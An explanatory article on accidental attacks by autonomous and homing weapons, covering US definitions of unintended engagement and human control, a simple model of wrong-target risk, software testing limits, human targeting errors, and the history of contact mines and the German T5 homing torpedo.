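# Accidental attacks by autonomous weapons and why militaries grew cautious

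## Unintended engagement and the degrees of human control

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Examples include some drones and the guns that defend a ship by shooting at incoming missiles on their own. These weapons can strike something their users never meant to hit, as can many simpler weapons that leave only the last part of an attack to a sensor. The US military calls this an unintended engagement. Cases range from the naval mines of the early twentieth century to the drones of the 2020s, and people still argue over how far these incidents made armed forces withdraw, restrict or redesign their weapons.

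On 12 December 1988, an F/A-18 Hornet from the aircraft carrier Constellation fired a Harpoon anti-ship missile without an explosive warhead at a hulk that the US Navy was using for target practice off Hawaii. An Indian freighter, the Jagvivek, was passing near the missile's path. According to a Navy statement printed in *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship, killing 1* (Deseret News, 1988), the missile's seeker, the sensor that finds a target and guides the missile to it, homed in on the freighter instead of the hulk. The missile hit the ship's superstructure near the radio room and killed a crewman.

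The reason for the freighter's presence was disputed from the start. The Navy said the ship had entered a closed area, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988). Notice of the exercise had gone out four days earlier, and a thorough search for ships and aircraft before firing was standard practice. The ship's captain, P.M. Mirchandani, told the Associated Press that the range had given him a course to steer and had told him he was clear 40 minutes before the impact. On either account, the missile appears to have worked properly. The aircraft launched it from beyond visual range of both ships, and it homed on a ship, as designed.

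### What counts as an unintended engagement

The usual definition of an unintended engagement comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the policy directive that US forces work under. The directive defines it as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition also covers collateral damage beyond what is allowed by the law of war, the commander's intent and the rules of engagement (a military's orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force). A strike on the right target therefore also counts if it kills far more bystanders than the commander had accepted.

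An engagement counts as unintended if people did not intend it, even if the weapon worked perfectly. The directive's definition of "failure" is correspondingly broad and includes human error, faulty software, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations as well as ordinary malfunctions. US policy accepts that some of these accidents will happen. Under the directive, minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It expressly does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk, which a force could do by never attacking anything.

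*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists the harms that can follow: civilian casualties, fratricide (an attack on one's own or allied forces) and unintended escalation in a crisis. In the Jagvivek accident, an American missile killed a civilian on an Indian ship, which could have caused an international incident. The State Department called the Indian embassy the same night to apologize, and the embassy planned no protest. Between hostile states at a tense time, the same accident could look like the start of an attack.

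### Who decides, and until when

Weapons differ in how much of the choice they leave to a person and how long that person can change the outcome. Scharre uses these differences to distinguish three types of control.

In semi-autonomous operation, the machine does part of the task, then waits for a person's approval. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the target a person has chosen. People often call this having a "human in the loop".

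In supervised autonomous operation, commonly called "human on the loop", the machine selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches. After deciding to switch it on, the person can only decide whether to interrupt. Scharre points out that interrupting always involves a delay, because the operator must first notice that something is wrong and then work out what to do, and the communications link may add further delay.

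In fully autonomous operation, where the human is "out of the loop", a person decides when and where to activate the machine but can't intervene in time to change what it does next. Scharre compares this to a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner finds out whether it worked properly after coming home.

A weapon's damage potential is the harm it could do if it failed, before someone corrected it or it ran out of ammunition. This depends largely on the delay between the failure and its correction.

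The Department of Defense classifies these weapons slightly differently. It treats supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon, because the machine selects the target whether or not a human supervises it. It also counts "fire and forget" homing missiles as semi-autonomous, although human control ends at launch and nobody can call the missile back. To qualify, crews must follow procedures that maximize the chance that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its search area are those an operator selected.

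In Scharre's account, operators have effective control when they can predict what a system will do in its surroundings and correct it when it does something else. With a fire-and-forget missile, they can only predict. A Navy petty officer told the Los Angeles Times that the Harpoon had a range of 65 miles and a speed of 684 miles an hour, so its longest flight would last a little under six minutes. Anyone who noticed the Jagvivek after launch would have had at most that long, and no way to stop or redirect the missile. The safety of the shot therefore depended on the belief that the sea around the hulk was empty.

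US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still uses the language of loops. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the doctrine as describing current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. The doctrine also envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is supervised operation.

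### The steps of an attack

Whether people or machines carry it out, an attack has roughly six steps: detecting a target, classifying it, deciding whether to attack, firing, guiding the weapon, and stopping the attack. A mistake at nearly any of these steps can lead to the wrong target being hit.

Detection means that a sensor or a lookout registers something. Jamming can hide an object, and a decoy can add a false one. Simply failing to notice a ship is also dangerous, because nobody will know to keep it out of the missile's way.

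Classification means determining what an object is, such as a warship or a freighter, a missile or an aircraft. The War Zone describes a classification error in *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. On 22 December 2024, during an attack by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebel movement, the crew of the US cruiser Gettysburg misclassified a friendly jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile.

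A person or a program then decides whether to attack. This step includes what the directive terms "target selection", the identification of a target or group of targets for engagement. A wrong classification leads to a wrong target here unless somebody questions it, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, makes that less likely. A person can also classify correctly and still misapply the rules of engagement.

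Firing is the release of the weapon. An operator may fire with the wrong contact marked, or a launcher may fire without a command.

Guidance steers the weapon until impact. With a homing weapon, this step can include a second target selection, which is easy to overlook. The pilot over the Pacific had already chosen a target, but the seeker then ran its own search and found a different object.

Stopping an engagement is the last chance to correct an earlier targeting error, but often there is no means of doing it. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended or, if they cannot, to break it off or obtain new input from the operator.

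The Department of Defense still classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it automatically acquires, tracks and identifies possible targets, points them out to operators, ranks the selected ones, times the shot and homes in on the target, as long as an operator decides which targets to attack. That decision may be the only step left to a human, and the operator may know only what the machine has detected and classified about the target.

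### Four kinds of accident

People use the word "accident" for events with quite different causes. Four kinds are worth keeping apart.

The Harpoon missile that hit the Jagvivek did not malfunction. It selected the wrong target, homing on a ship that no person had picked out. The Harpoon is not autonomous in the directive's sense, so this kind of error is not limited to weapons that are.

In the opposite case, a wrong human decision on machine data, the weapon attacks exactly the target a person picked, but the person has misidentified it. The Gettysburg is a likely example. The cruiser fired two missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets in the belief that they were anti-ship missiles, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, and the Navy's investigators concluded that the captain's decision to engage was "neither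 reasonable nor prudent". One jet was lost, but its crew ejected and survived. The carrier group had been under threat from missiles and drones, but officials insisted that the shootdown was still preventable, as The Aviationist noted in *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The captain made the decision to fire, however much the ship's equipment or the people reading it contributed to the mistake.

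In a mechanical malfunction, equipment does something it was not designed to do. In September 1982, for example, a Harpoon missile launched from the Danish frigate Peder Skram during an exercise. The Danish navy found that nobody had activated the launch key. The missile flew 34 kilometres and exploded among summer cottages that neither a person nor a program had selected as a target.

The remaining kind is a correctly executed attack on a wrongly listed target. Suppose planners list a building as an ammunition depot, but it became a school some years ago. After that mistake, the crew receives the right coordinates, the weapon hits the building, and every step of the attack goes as it should.

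An accidental attack is a malfunction if the equipment acted outside its design. If the equipment worked as designed but struck something other than what a person had selected, or if no person had selected anything, the machine selected wrongly. If it struck what a person had selected, the mistake lies in a human choice, and these cases can be divided further by whether that person was judging live sensor data or working from a list.

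Some cases are hard to classify. A programming error that makes an autonomous weapon confuse a bus with a tank counts as a wrong selection because it results in a choice of target, though it could be mistaken for a malfunction. A crew that has seconds to approve what a screen shows makes a human decision under this scheme, though perhaps one involving very little judgment. The scheme identifies who or what made the last choice of target, but it does not assign blame.

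The directive's definition is also somewhat hard to apply here. The captain of the Gettysburg meant to hit the contact the ship fired at, and planners who list a school as a depot mean to hit that building. It seems natural to call both cases unintended engagements, because nobody meant to target a friendly jet or a school. But a narrow reading of the definition could exclude them, because the force hit the object that people had picked.

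It matters what caused an accident because different causes have different remedies. Having people select targets prevents machines from selecting the wrong ones, but it doesn't fix a faulty launcher or an outdated target list, and it leaves more decisions to people, who also make mistakes. Even a spectacular accident is weak evidence about autonomy if a faulty launcher caused it.

### Why the definitions are disputed

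Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons do not. Gubrud (2015) objected in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the 2012 version of the directive thus gives a green light to anything that fits the semi-autonomous definition, including weapons meant to kill people. The 2023 version keeps the exemption.

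A naval mine fits the literal definition of an autonomous weapon about as well as any weapon does, because once someone lays and arms it, it attacks whatever sets it off. But the Department of Defense excludes mines from the directive.

A homing missile is harder to classify because the definition depends on the word "select". According to a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, the definition excludes fire-and-forget weapons. It also excludes loitering munitions (single-use flying weapons that can circle an area before striking) when a person has designated the target in advance. This interpretation fits the pilot's selection of the hulk much better than the seeker's selection of the freighter. Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, raised the same doubt with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, when she asked whether "select"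 here means "detect".

The phrase "specific target group" in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is hard to apply to drones that recognise targets by machine vision. An operator may select a group instead of a single target, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as a model of tank. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, but Tan thinks that doing so would arguably break the link to the original human judgment. This view is hard to dispute, because by then the drones are searching an area for anything that looks like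 a tank, as an autonomous weapon would, and the operator's selection is mostly nominal.

Some weapons also fall under different US definitions depending on the mode in which the crew runs them. *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, from the Lieber Institute, the military law institute at West Point, cites C-RAM, a system that defends against incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

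Other governments define autonomy differently. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction". *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* objects that this standard comes close to requiring general artificial intelligence. Under that definition, the mine, the missile and the drone are not autonomous. The American wording may also change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

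## What decides how much harm a targeting error does

Two weapons with the same seeker can make the same targeting error and do very different amounts of harm. Scharre therefore separates the probability of a failure from its consequences, which depend on the weapon's damage potential. Damage potential depends partly on what he calls inherent hazard, meaning the weapon's armament and the kind of target it looks for. A 2,000-pound bomb is more hazardous than a taser, and a weapon that attacks people puts civilians at more risk than one that attacks only tanks or radars. Damage potential also grows with the time between failure and correction, the rate of fire, the amount of ammunition and the distance the weapon can cover.

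These factors depend on each other. A long delay matters less if the weapon has only one shot, and a full magazine matters less if an operator can step in after the first shot. If the weapon fires faster than people can react, having someone watch it does very little to limit the harm.

### Four anti-radar weapons

Scharre compares four weapons that home in on enemy radars. He supposes that all four use the same type of seeker and the same targeting software, and that the software starts mistaking friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

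The HARM is an American missile that a pilot launches at a known or likely radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes, and its seeker detects radars only within a limited area. A friendly radar is in danger only if it lies inside that area during the short time the seeker is on. Each launch needs a new human decision, so the pilot can stop firing after one mistaken shot.

The Harpy is a loitering munition that can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours. Its operators need only a rough idea of where the enemy's radars are. With the same fault, it is more likely than the HARM to hit a wrong target, because it searches a wider area for longer, but each Harpy can still destroy only one. Operators who learn of the fault can keep the remaining Harpies on the ground, but they may have no way to recall those already in the air.

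The other two weapons were hypothetical when Scharre wrote in 2016. One is a drone that searches as widely as a Harpy but sends its findings to a human controller and needs approval before it launches a HARM-like missile. If its software were faulty, it would send a series of bad requests, and the controller could refuse them or, after one mistake, end the mission. The other drone launches without approval, so it could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. Depending on its design, it might fly for 8 to 24 hours and cover thousands of miles.

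The four weapons also leave different decisions to the person who launches them. A pilot with a HARM can consider whether a particular radar stands in the middle of a town, while someone who launches a Harpy can only judge whether attacking radars somewhere in the area is acceptable. Because a drone comes back, a commander might send one to patrol a tense border before any fighting has begun. If it destroyed a genuine enemy radar there, it would have started the hostilities even though its seeker had worked perfectly.

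### A model of the search area

A simple model shows how much the search area matters. It is an illustration, not part of Scharre's analysis, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose a weapon sweeps an area of A square kilometres containing ρ objects per square kilometre that it could mistake for targets, and it accepts each one as a target with probability q. On average it will accept ρqA wrong objects. If the objects are scattered at random, the chance that it accepts none is exp(−ρqA), so the chance of a wrong attack is 1 − exp(−ρqA), assuming the weapon does not meet a real target first.

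Let there be one confusable object in every 10 km², and let the seeker accept one in a hundred of them. Then ρq is 0.001 per km². A weapon that sweeps 30 km² has about a 3% chance of attacking something wrong, and one that sweeps 1,000 km² has about a 63% chance, with exactly the same seeker. The second area is some 33 times the first, which is also roughly the ratio between the Harpy's endurance and the HARM's flight time. (A real comparison would also need their speeds and fields of view.)

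For the drones, assume six missiles and a search area of 5,000 km². If a drone asks permission, assume its controller wrongly approves one bad request in ten.

| Weapon | Area swept | Chance of at least one wrong attack | Average number of wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | 30 km² | 3% | 0.03 |
| Loitering munition | 1,000 km² | 63% | 0.63 |
| Drone that asks permission | 5,000 km² | 39% | 0.5 |
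| Drone that does not ask | 5,000 km² | 99% | 4.5 |

In this example, the drone that asks permission does better than the loitering munition, although it searches five times the area. That result depends on the controller rejecting wrong targets. If automation bias leads the controller to approve everything, the third row becomes identical to the fourth. Scharre states this assumption explicitly, saying that the person must have enough information to decide and that the approval must be more than a formality.

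Extra ammunition lets a weapon make more than one mistake. Over the same 1,000 km², the drone that attacks without human approval is no more likely than the loitering munition to make a first mistake, but it has a 26% chance of making at least two.

Real targets make a wrong attack less likely, because the munition usually uses its only warhead on one of them first. If the area holds four real radars for every object that the munition would wrongly accept, the chance of a wrong attack over 1,000 km² falls from 63% to about 20%. Such a weapon may therefore be most dangerous where the intelligence was wrong and there are no radars at all.

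### When identical weapons share a flaw

So far the model has treated each weapon separately. Scharre argues that militaries must also consider the total damage that all weapons of the same type in operation could do, because a software flaw in one is likely to be in all the others. People vary more, so although one soldier's mistake can kill many, thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

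Suppose each of 50 loitering munitions has a 1% chance of a defect that makes it attack a wrong target. The average is half a wrong attack for the whole fleet, whether the defects are independent or shared. If they are independent, as with badly soldered parts, the chance of five or more wrong attacks is about 1 in 7,000. If the defect is in software that all 50 share, there is a 99% chance of no wrong attacks and a 1% chance of 50. With drones carrying six missiles each instead of the munitions, the worst case would be 300 wrong attacks.

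An enemy could also look for the shared flaw and use hacking, false signals or what Scharre calls behavioural hacking (exploiting a system's predictable reactions) to trigger the same failure in many weapons at once. The 1% in the example is therefore too low for war, where the enemy is trying to raise it.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow argued that careful engineering can't remove flaws of this kind from certain systems. These systems are both complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so a failure in one part spreads to the next before anyone can intervene. In his view, serious accidents in such systems are inevitable given enough time, and in that sense normal.

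His main example was the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. As Scharre retells it, on 28 March 1979 a leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. The emergency pumps came on, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. Another valve opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this happened in 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

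No single failure here was remarkable. The operators couldn't correct the problem because they couldn't tell what it was. Complexity raises damage potential because it lengthens the time from failure to correction, even when a person is present and has the means to act. A weapon that goes straight from classifying an object to attacking it is also tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, and a pause for human approval adds some slack.

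Other researchers, including Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, asked why some organisations run dangerous technology for long periods with so few accidents. They studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid, and called them high-reliability organisations. These organisations put safety first, train constantly and encourage everyone to look out for small signs of trouble. Dietterich (2018), who describes this research in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, concludes that when AI is used for high-risk work, the people and the AI together need to function as a high-reliability organisation.

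This research also answers a dilemma in Perrow's theory. Complex systems need people on the spot who can make their own decisions, whereas tightly coupled systems need central control, and an organisation apparently can't have both. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), high-reliability organisations manage both by leaving decisions to the people on the spot but giving everyone the same goals and attitude to safety.

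Perrow's theory also covers fewer disasters than some of its users suggest. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that Perrow himself contrasted the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, Chernobyl and the Bhopal chemical leak with normal accidents, and blamed them on serious failures of management. Scharre nevertheless counts Challenger among his examples. If Perrow was right, better-run organisations could have prevented all three disasters.

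It is less clear that a good organisation can protect people from a weapon once it has been launched. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, questions whether a culture of reliability among operators is enough when the system works largely without them. Safety also competes with other military aims. A commander may prefer radio silence to a link that would let someone monitor the weapon and shut it down, and won't want the weapon to be so predictable that the enemy can counter it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) similarly suggests that military organisations may find it especially hard to build reliable combinations of people and machines.

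UNIDIR argues that backup safeguards can cause accidents, because they add interactions that nobody foresees and encourage operators to take more risks. A human supervisor is one such backup, and may have a very incomplete picture of what the machine is doing.

High-reliability research gives some reason to think that a disciplined crew can maintain, program and launch an autonomous weapon safely. Its lessons are harder to apply to the two and a half hours after launch, when the weapon is in the air and nobody is there to notice the first small sign of trouble.

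### What testing can and can't establish

Militaries can find many faults by testing, but not all. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of software, though rigorous testing has in some cases cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, which would still contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors at those lower rates. NASA removed practically all errors from the space shuttle's software, but the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines, and the process took so much labour that Scharre considers it unfeasible for larger systems.

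Many failures also come from a combination of circumstances that nobody thought to test. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. The engineers obviously knew about the date line, but their tests had missed what the software would do there.

Showing that errors are rare takes many trials. To be 95% confident that a weapon makes a wrong attack in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters, a tester needs about 30,000 encounters without an error. Even then, the result holds only if the test encounters resemble those in the war, which is especially hard to achieve for software that learns from data.

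Engineers wrote the rules that older air-defence systems follow, so they can usually trace why a system acted as it did. A neural network derives its rules from examples, and its designers may not know what those rules are. Scharre describes an experiment in which networks that were generally good at recognising images identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence. People therefore can't reliably predict when a weapon that uses such a network will fail by judging which objects look alike to them.

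The more practical problem is distribution shift, where the data a system receives in use differs from its training data. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested programs that find landmines on the ground in drone and robot images. The programs ranked differently in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, so a buyer who chose the best performer on familiar images could have picked the wrong one for the field. Larger models were not consistently more robust to the change than smaller ones. Finding mines is a different task from choosing targets, but a change of terrain, light or viewing angle can affect both.

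A test measures q on the test range, but q may be quite different in the next war, and the weapon may give no sign of the change. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) examined a common way to estimate a radar detector's performance when nobody can check its answers, which is to average the detector's own confidence. These estimates tended to be too high when conditions shifted, so an operator who relied on them might not notice that the detector had become less accurate.

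Separate software can watch for the shift itself. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) studied three such tools, measuring how often they are right and also how long they take, which, according to the paper, earlier evaluations had overlooked. For a weapon, this delay is part of the time from failure to correction, and an alarm that comes after an attack can help only with later ones.

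Test scores can also leave out the most important distinction. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested publicly available models on new military imagery. To compare models trained on civilian data, the researchers grouped cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into a single "vehicle" class. This is a sensible way to test whether a model detects vehicles, but even a perfect score would not show that it can tell a bus from a tank. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of target recognition in radar images, sets a much more demanding goal that includes handling unfamiliar types of target, new imaging conditions and jamming.

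At least one military case has been reported. The image-recognition part of Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing surveillance imagery, at first learned only from Middle Eastern and Afghan data. When the US tried to use it to follow refugee movements in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, it was of little use until its developers added satellite images of Ukraine. This account comes from an April 2026 policy paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, which took it from a podcast, so the details are second-hand. The case does suggest that more data can fix the problem once people notice it. Analysts can spot the problem on a screen much more easily than a munition can detect it in flight.

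### People also make mistakes

None of this proves that autonomous weapons would do more harm overall. Soldiers choose wrong targets too, and a machine that rarely makes mistakes could kill fewer bystanders in total than soldiers who make them often, even if its worst mistake killed more than any of theirs.

This objection has some empirical support. CNA (2018), a US non-profit that analyses military operations, found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification, the mistaken belief that civilians were a military target. In Kunar province in May 2011, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week saw people moving rocks on a nearby ridge, one of whom seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. The soldiers attacked, killing one girl and wounding four. The girls had been cutting grass with sickles. In the 2003 invasion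 of Iraq, friendly fire caused 19 of 109 US casualties, or 17%.

Human errors can be prolonged or shared. At Nasiriyah in March 2003, American A-10 aircraft attacked US Marines at least eight times over about 20 minutes, after a controller wrongly said that no friendly forces were north of a bridge. At least 10 Marines died. People who rely on the same bad information can all make the same mistake, which weakens Scharre's point about human diversity. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, a Predator drone crew followed a group of vehicles for hours and described them to troops on the ground in more threatening terms than the crew's own image analysts had used. The troops never learned that the analysts had reported children. Helicopters then attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties.

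Yet the Uruzgan attack also shows why Scharre wants a person involved. The helicopter pilots stopped firing when they saw people in brightly coloured clothing running from the vehicles and realised that they might be women. The same sight would not have stopped a weapon programmed with a fixed definition of its target.

Machines may have some advantages over soldiers, who often fire because they think they are about to be killed. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that an uncrewed system can wait or move closer for a better look, since its commanders can accept losing it. This advantage comes from taking people out of danger, though, which a remotely controlled drone would also do.

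In *AI and Autonomy in War*, Lewis (2018) considers how accurate a machine would have to be. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that it must be perfect, because people can expect human soldiers not to target civilians. Lewis replies that actual soldiers don't meet this standard, and instead adopts one proposed by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, that the machine should pose no more risk to civilians than a human soldier would. This test seems more reasonable for comparing real weapons, but applying it requires data.

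CNA recommends that states compare the rates of inadvertent engagements, its term for mistaken attacks on civilians or friendly forces, for autonomous and other weapons. An earlier study compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan and found that drones caused civilian casualty incidents at 10 times the rate, despite their good cameras and precise weapons. CNA attributes this to complicated command arrangements and poor information sharing, and warns that the figure applies only to that time and setting. People made the firing decisions in both cases, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of autonomy, but it is a good reason not to predict error rates from a weapon's specifications.

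The comparison would settle the question only if it matched missions and surroundings, since a machine that does well over open sea might do badly in a town. The error rate also depends on the denominator. According to Brookings, US Patriot air-defence batteries faced about 4,000 friendly aircraft flights for each enemy missile attack in the first month of the 2003 Iraq war. At that ratio, a system that mistakes one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile has an error rate of 0.025% per friendly flight but about 50% per alarm.

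For the people at risk, the relevant figure is the number of wrongful deaths and injuries for the same military result, counted by investigators who look for civilian victims. They would also need the total number of attacks. If autonomy makes attacks cheaper and quicker, a force may carry out more of them, and total harm could rise even as harm per attack falls.

Even good data of this kind could miss a flaw that a whole fleet shares. In the example of the 50 munitions, 99 campaigns out of 100 would record no wrong attacks, and the weapon would look far safer than any soldier. A military with only this record would still have reason to limit how many identical weapons it puts in the air at once, or to require a way to recall them.

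## Mines and homing torpedoes, 1907–1945

The contact mine is about the simplest weapon that attacks without anyone choosing the target. It is a floating case of explosive, and in the common anchored type a cable holds it a few metres below the surface. It explodes when a hull hits one of the horns on its casing, and a fishing boat can set it off as easily as a battleship. In the search-area model, q (the chance that the weapon accepts a wrong object) is close to 1 for any ship that touches the mine. Engineers in the early twentieth century had no practical way to lower q, so protecting merchant ships meant limiting where mines lay and how long they stayed dangerous.

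### Hague Convention VIII

During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies mined the waters around Port Arthur, the Russian naval base in Manchuria. Some of the mines broke loose and drifted into shipping lanes, where they sank neutral vessels, including Chinese fishing boats and junks, even after the fighting ended.

In October 1907 a peace conference at The Hague responded with Convention VIII, on automatic submarine contact mines. Its preamble, in the text that the U.S. State Department published, concedes that states could not yet agree to forbid these mines, so the aim was to restrict them. Article I contains three bans:

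- Navies may not lay unanchored mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them.
- They may not lay anchored mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose.
- They may not use torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

The bans reduce the damage a weapon can do by requiring it to become harmless once it has left the situation its user had in mind, though they do not make it any better at telling ships apart. For much the same reason, some current treaty proposals would limit where and for how long autonomous weapons can operate.

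The rest of the Convention is much weaker. Belligerents promised only "to do their utmost" to make anchored mines that stayed in place harmless "within a limited time", with no fixed deadline. If they stopped watching a minefield, they had to warn shipowners as soon as military needs allowed, whereas a neutral state that mined its own coast had to warn them in advance. Article II prohibits mining an enemy's ports with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, so a navy could mine a busy trading port if it claimed to be targeting warships as well. States whose mines did not meet the new standards only had to convert them "as soon as possible".

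The most damaging provision was probably Article VII, under which the rules applied only if every belligerent in a war was a party to the treaty. Russia is missing from the list of signatories in the U.S. Department of Defense's copy of the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), and the Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that Bulgaria signed but never ratified it. Both countries fought in the First World War, and the absence of either was enough to make the rules inapplicable. *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, a legal history of the treaty, concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war.

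Newer types of mine also fell outside the Convention, which covers only mines that a ship has to touch. By 1944 British naval intelligence knew of three types of mine that German submarines laid through their torpedo tubes, and all three reacted to a ship's magnetism or noise. The same legal history nevertheless finds that the Convention influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice even without a treaty.

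### How a torpedo homes on noise

A conventional torpedo of the period ran at a set depth on a course held by a gyroscope, so it missed if the target turned in time. Naval engineers had talked about homing torpedoes since early in the century. According to the Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946*, a history of the American programme, they could not seriously develop one until electronics improved in the mid-1930s. Germany began work then, but gave the project low priority from 1939 to 1942 because it expected a short war.

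The homing torpedoes that reached combat were passive, meaning they sent out no signal and only picked up noise from ships. Most of this noise came from cavitation, the forming and collapsing of bubbles around a fast-turning propeller. The American Mark 24 had four hydrophones (underwater microphones) around its middle, on the left, right, top and bottom. The torpedo's body blocked sound from the far side, so a ship to the left produced a stronger signal in the left hydrophone. A circuit turned the rudder towards the stronger side, by an angle proportional to the difference between the left and right signals. Once the two signals were equal, the torpedo was pointing at the noise. The top and bottom hydrophones steered it up and down in the same way.

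This mechanism can locate a noise but cannot identify whose it is. The German T5 was somewhat more selective. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the German designers tuned it to frequencies around 24.5 kHz, typical of the propellers of a convoy escort moving at 10 to 18 knots. But a German submarine running fast on the surface could make similar noise.

Distance made the problem worse. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance. A submarine 100 yards from the torpedo then produces as strong a signal as an escort 300 yards away with nine times the sound power. The torpedo may therefore turn towards the submarine that fired it, even though the escort is much louder.

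### The T5

The T5 torpedo, which the Germans called Zaunkönig (wren) and the Allies called the Gnat, was mainly a weapon against convoy escorts. German submarines first used it widely in September 1943. British naval intelligence worked out how it operated in a chapter of a 1944 report, now in the U-boat Archive's *German U-Boat Torpedoes and Mines*, and estimated its speed at 24 knots and its range at about 6,000 yards. The seeker could detect an escort moving at 15 knots from roughly 300 yards, and its signals then overrode the course the crew had set.

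To protect the submarine, the T5 ran straight for a minimum distance before its seeker began steering. The British thought this distance was "probably" about 700 yards, while the caption to *GNAT file photo* on WW2DB, an online war database, gives 400 metres. The warhead armed separately, 250 metres after firing, according to the U-boat Archive.

On either figure, a submarine that had not followed its torpedo was out of the seeker's range when homing began. But at 24 knots the straight run lasted only about 30 to 50 seconds, and the torpedo could run for another six minutes or more. British intelligence believed that one setting, meant for approaching targets, might make it circle. If the torpedo circled, or turned after missing its target, the submarine could come within the seeker's range again.

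German crews therefore also had to take precautions after firing. The WW2DB caption describes standing orders to dive to 60 metres and stop the engines. Stopping the engines removed the propeller noise, and diving took the submarine well below the torpedo, whose depth gear the British believed went no deeper than 40 feet (about 12 metres).

In November 1943, *Current Order No. 63* (U-boat Archive, 1943) told submarines crossing heavily patrolled waters to keep T5 homing torpedoes ready in their tubes at night. If the captain was not on the bridge, the officer of the watch had to order a crash dive after firing. Crews could not fire at another submarine unless they had definitely identified it as an enemy. They also had to keep the tube secured until the moment of firing, because a short circuit on one boat had caused an accident with a T5.

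### Submarines that may have sunk themselves

The evidence is thin that the T5 sank two of the submarines that fired it, U-972 and U-377, though writers on the torpedo often say it did. U-972 disappeared in the North Atlantic after 15 December 1943, with no survivors. McLachlan, in the popular account *Did This U-boat Sink Herself With One of Her Own Torpedoes?*, says the theory "cannot be confirmed" and mentions the rival belief that an Allied ship sank her.

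German records do little to settle the matter. The U-boat command's position list for 16 January 1944, in the U-boat Archive's *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log* (1944), still includes both submarines, a month after U-972 went missing. This doesn't prove that either was still afloat, because the command kept plotting boats that had stopped reporting. The U-boat Archive's *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log* (1943) shows that U-420 last reported on 20 October 1943 and that the command did not presume it lost until 3 December. Gaps this long make it hard to date a loss, let alone attribute it to a particular torpedo, so both cases are best treated as possible but unproven.

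The danger was apparently real. According to McLachlan, the crew of U-862 had to crash-dive to 200 feet and go silent to stop their own torpedo from homing on them. This case is better evidence than the two disappearances because the submarine survived, though the account is second-hand.

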